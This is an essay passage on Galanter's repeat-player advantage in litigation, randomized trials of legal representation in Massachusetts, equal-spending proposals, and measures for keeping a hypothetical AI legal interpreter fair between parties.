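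In 1976 Galanter wrote that "upgrading of party capacity holds the greatest promise" for giving people access to the benefits of law. He argued that the most significant gap in the use of law was between individuals and organisations, not between rich and poor individuals. An organised group can check whether a good rule takes effect and sue if it does not. It also has a stake in future cases, so its opponent gains less by choosing which claims to settle.

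Some people are hard to organise, however. A large group whose members each lose a little may never form, and shoplifters are unlikely to campaign openly for their shared interest. Accident victims have no lasting membership as a group, because anyone may be a careless driver one year and a victim the next. Even inside a union, a worker with a grievance can be a one-shotter against the union's officials. Public officials can bring claims on people's behalf, but Galanter noted that they tend to wait for complaints and avoid suing respectable institutions. Arizona's attorney general learned that "anybody who is anybody serves on a hospital board of directors" when the head of the state's consumer protection division began to investigate hospital prices.

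### What an offer of a lawyer changed

Galanter ranked the four routes by argument, not experiment. Legal services are the easiest to test, because most providers have to turn people away and can choose at random whom to help.

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) tested the effect of offering workers representation in appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. An official first grants or refuses the benefit, and the worker or the former employer can then appeal to an administrative judge, who hears the case afresh. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers randomly selected 78 of 207 callers to receive an offer of representation from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students under faculty supervision. The clinic gave the other 129 the names of other providers.

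Workers who received the offer won 76 per cent of their appeals and the others won 72 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers' preferred estimate of the offer's effect ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 9. The offer did delay cases, which took 53 days on average with it and 37 without it, probably because the students needed time to prepare. Officials had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the clinic's clients, who would eventually win their appeals, so the offer probably made many of them wait longer for their money.

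This does not show that a lawyer is useless in such appeals. Greiner and Pattanayak randomised only the offer of representation, and about 39 per cent of the workers who did not get it seem to have found a representative elsewhere. Their estimate of the effect of actually having a representative ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which is too wide to be useful. The clinic's callers were also unusual. Among those without the offer who had brought the appeal themselves, 65 per cent won, compared with 47 per cent across the state. People who telephone a law clinic may be more capable than others, or have stronger cases, and so need its help less. A lawyer could also have little to add if the legal issues are simple or the judges help unrepresented people.

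Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy ran two similar trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. In a district court, almost all the tenants first got a staff lawyer's help with their written answer to the landlord's claim and their requests for evidence. Some tenants, chosen at random, then got an offer of full representation. About two-thirds of those tenants kept their homes, compared with about a third of the others. In a housing court, an offer of full representation made no detectable difference.

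In the district court study, the provider sought out tenants early and screened them, and its lawyers were confrontational. In the housing court, tenants arrived on the day of the hearing and went straight to a housing specialist, who could investigate, predicted how the case would go and pressed both sides to settle. The talks rarely failed, but when they did, the judge also pushed for a settlement.

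Two courts are too few to show which difference mattered. The housing specialists may already have been doing some of a lawyer's work, as Galanter's active courts would, which would be good for tenants. Or hurried talks may have led tenants to accept poor terms whether or not they had a lawyer. Either would explain why the offer made no difference.

In the district court study, the tenants who did not get the offer had already received professional help with their documents, and two-thirds of them still lost their homes. An AI system that only drafts a tenant's answer provides much the same limited help. One that could also investigate, negotiate and respond at the hearing would be closer to full representation.

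A trial of AI help would face the same problem as the Harvard trial, but more severely, because any tenant in the comparison group could use a chatbot at home. The trial would then measure how much better the supplied system was than whatever tenants found themselves. It would also need to include tenants who do not seek help, since they may gain most. In Memphis, thousands of tenants face eviction every month, far more than a local assistance programme could help. In *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, a Proof Over Precedent podcast episode about the programme, a researcher argued that a lottery is both a fair way to share out scarce help and a credible way to evaluate it.

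### Equal spending

Legal aid gives the weaker side a lawyer but does not limit what the stronger side can spend. In a 1988 article, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined a more radical proposal, which is to make the two sides' spending equal. One argument for it is that a litigant who pays for a better lawyer reduces the opponent's chance of winning, whereas most purchases, such as better medical care, do not leave anyone else worse off.

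Suppose that the merits of a case are even, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The claimant would gain 100 by winning. The defendant would lose 400 by losing, because the ruling would govern later claims. If the claimant spends *c* and the defendant spends *d*, the claimant expects to gain

100*c*/(*c* + *d*) − *c*

and the defendant expects to lose

400*c*/(*c* + *d*) + *d*.

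Each side keeps spending until another pound would bring it less than a pound. The claimant ends up spending 16 and the defendant 64, so the defendant wins 80 per cent of the time. This happens even if both sides can afford any amount, because the defendant has four times as much at stake. A limit of 16 on each side would make the chances even and cut total spending from 80 to 32. If the state instead paid to bring the claimant up to 64, the chances would also be even, but total spending would rise to 128.

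A limit therefore saves money when spending only changes each side's chance of winning. But some spending helps the judge get the answer right. If the defendant's extra 48 would have paid for finding the decisive document, the limit makes a wrong decision more likely. Subsidies avoid this problem but can fund a very expensive contest over a small claim. Matching what McDonald's spent on suing Steel and Morris would have cost the British government about £10 million.

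The objection from liberty is that people should be free to spend their own money to defend themselves. It is most persuasive when an individual faces prison or ruin, and much less persuasive when a company is fighting a routine claim. Courts already limit the length of briefs and the time for oral argument, which restricts how parties can use their money without limiting how much they spend. Subsidies don't restrict anyone unless the richer side has to pay for them.

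Enforcement may be the hardest problem. A company's salaried lawyers work on many matters, and it may have paid for its standard contract and record-keeping years before the dispute. Allies can pay for research or file supporting briefs. Even perfect enforcement would not give the two sides equal means, since a claimant who has to reconstruct events needs more money than a company with a complete file. The defendant could still avoid a bad precedent by offering the claimant much more than the claim is worth.

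### Measures for an AI interpreter

An AI interpreter would make parity easier to enforce during the hearing, because its operator could supply the advocates and measure how much computing they use. Galanter's routes and equal spending are published proposals, but the five measures in the table are inferences from the evidence about human courts and AI judges.

| Measure | Advantage it removes | Advantage it leaves | Main cost | Basis |
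|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same advocate model and computing budget for both sides | A better model and more drafts | Better records and instructions | Both sides share the model's blind spots | Partly tested, in contests between copies of one model |
| Repeated runs with the order of argument reversed | Luck, and a favourable place in the order | A more persuasive brief | At least twice the computing | Suttle and Lillis measured the effect of order, but did not test this as a remedy |
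| Equal access to rehearsal | A private copy to practise on | Skill in using the practice runs | More people can look for the interpreter's weaknesses | Inference from the arithmetic of rehearsal |
| Some questions drawn by lot | Full control over which questions arise | A stronger advocate on each question | Hearings without a real dispute | Inference from selective litigation |
| Readings that stay provisional until argued again | A single win that binds for good | The ability to win again | Uncertainty for people who rely on the reading | Inference from how precedents accumulate |

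Giving both sides the same model does not equalize their information. When Suttle and Lillis set a model against a copy of itself, the better-informed copy won more often. A landlord's files would similarly help its advocate. A party could also write its argument with a better model elsewhere and submit the result as instructions. The operator could accept only facts from the parties, but someone would then have to decide what counts as fact and what counts as argument. If the shared model tends to overlook a good argument for tenants, it will also do so in every tenancy case, whereas a rival model might find it.

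Alternatively, the operator could let the parties bring any advocate they like and add a competent public advocate on each side. This would be closer to the European principle of equality of arms. The strongest advocates would keep some advantage, but people would have less reason to evade the arrangement.

Reversing the order would need only a second run. If the two runs disagree, running the case many more times and going with the majority would reduce the role of luck but increase the better advocate's advantage. Suppose the interpreter finds for the stronger advocate in 58 per cent of runs on an evenly balanced question. If the majority of 101 runs decided the case, that advocate's owner would win about 95 per cent of the time. It would be safer to publish how the extra runs split, and to treat a close split as a sign that the question is still open.

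The operator could equalize rehearsal by keeping the only copies of the interpreter and giving each side the same number of practice runs. This would not work with an open-weight model, because anyone could run it privately and the party with the most computing power could rehearse the most. Equal access would also help with settlement, because the injured pedestrian could find out what her claim was worth before accepting an offer. She might still accept too little, because knowing the odds would not make her better able to bear a loss.

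Drawing questions by lot limits what a party can gain by choosing them. In the earlier example of 100 open questions, an owner whose advocate won 58 per cent of the time would raise the 60 questions that suited it and win about 30 more than it lost. Suppose the interpreter still hears 60 questions, but the owner chooses only 30 and the other 30 are drawn by lot from the rest. The owner would lead by about 22 on the questions it chose and expect to trail by about 3 on the others, so its overall lead would fall to about 20. If all 60 were drawn by lot, the lead would be about 10, entirely because of the better advocate.

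People with a stake in a question drawn by lot might not come forward to argue it, so the operator would have to supply advocates for both sides. Someone would also have to write the list of questions and could leave out the awkward ones. Judges often refuse hypothetical questions because a real dispute shows them what a ruling will do to people, and an interpreter that answered such questions would lack that information. A lottery does have one advantage over the active courts that Galanter described. It can run without officials continuing to take the initiative, which California's commission depended on.

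Making readings provisional seems a natural answer to the problem of a skewed ruling that lasts, but its effect depends on who argues the second time. Suppose that a reading becomes settled only if two separate hearings agree, and that the owner's advocate has a 58 per cent chance of winning each of them. On 100 questions, the owner wins both hearings about 34 times and loses both about 18 times, and roughly half of the questions stay open. Its lead among the settled readings is still 16, the same as after a single round of hearings, because

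0.58² − 0.42² = 0.58 − 0.42.

If the advocates at the second hearing are equally good, the owner wins both hearings 29 times and loses both 21 times, so its lead halves to 8. The operator therefore needs to equalise the advocates at the second hearing, even if it could not do so at the first. This would make things harder for people who have to plan around the founding text, since a provisional reading might change after they had relied on it.

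None of these measures gives a one-shotter a reason to refuse a generous settlement, so Galanter's case for organising the parties applies to an AI interpreter as well. The weakest form of organisation he described was a clearing house through which one-shotters would share what they had learned about their opponents. It would make information easier to get and give companies a reason to care about their reputation among people they will deal with only once. AI advisers could make a clearing house much cheaper to run. For example, a tenant's adviser could look up what the same landlord had offered others in a similar position, unless those tenants had agreed to keep their settlements secret.
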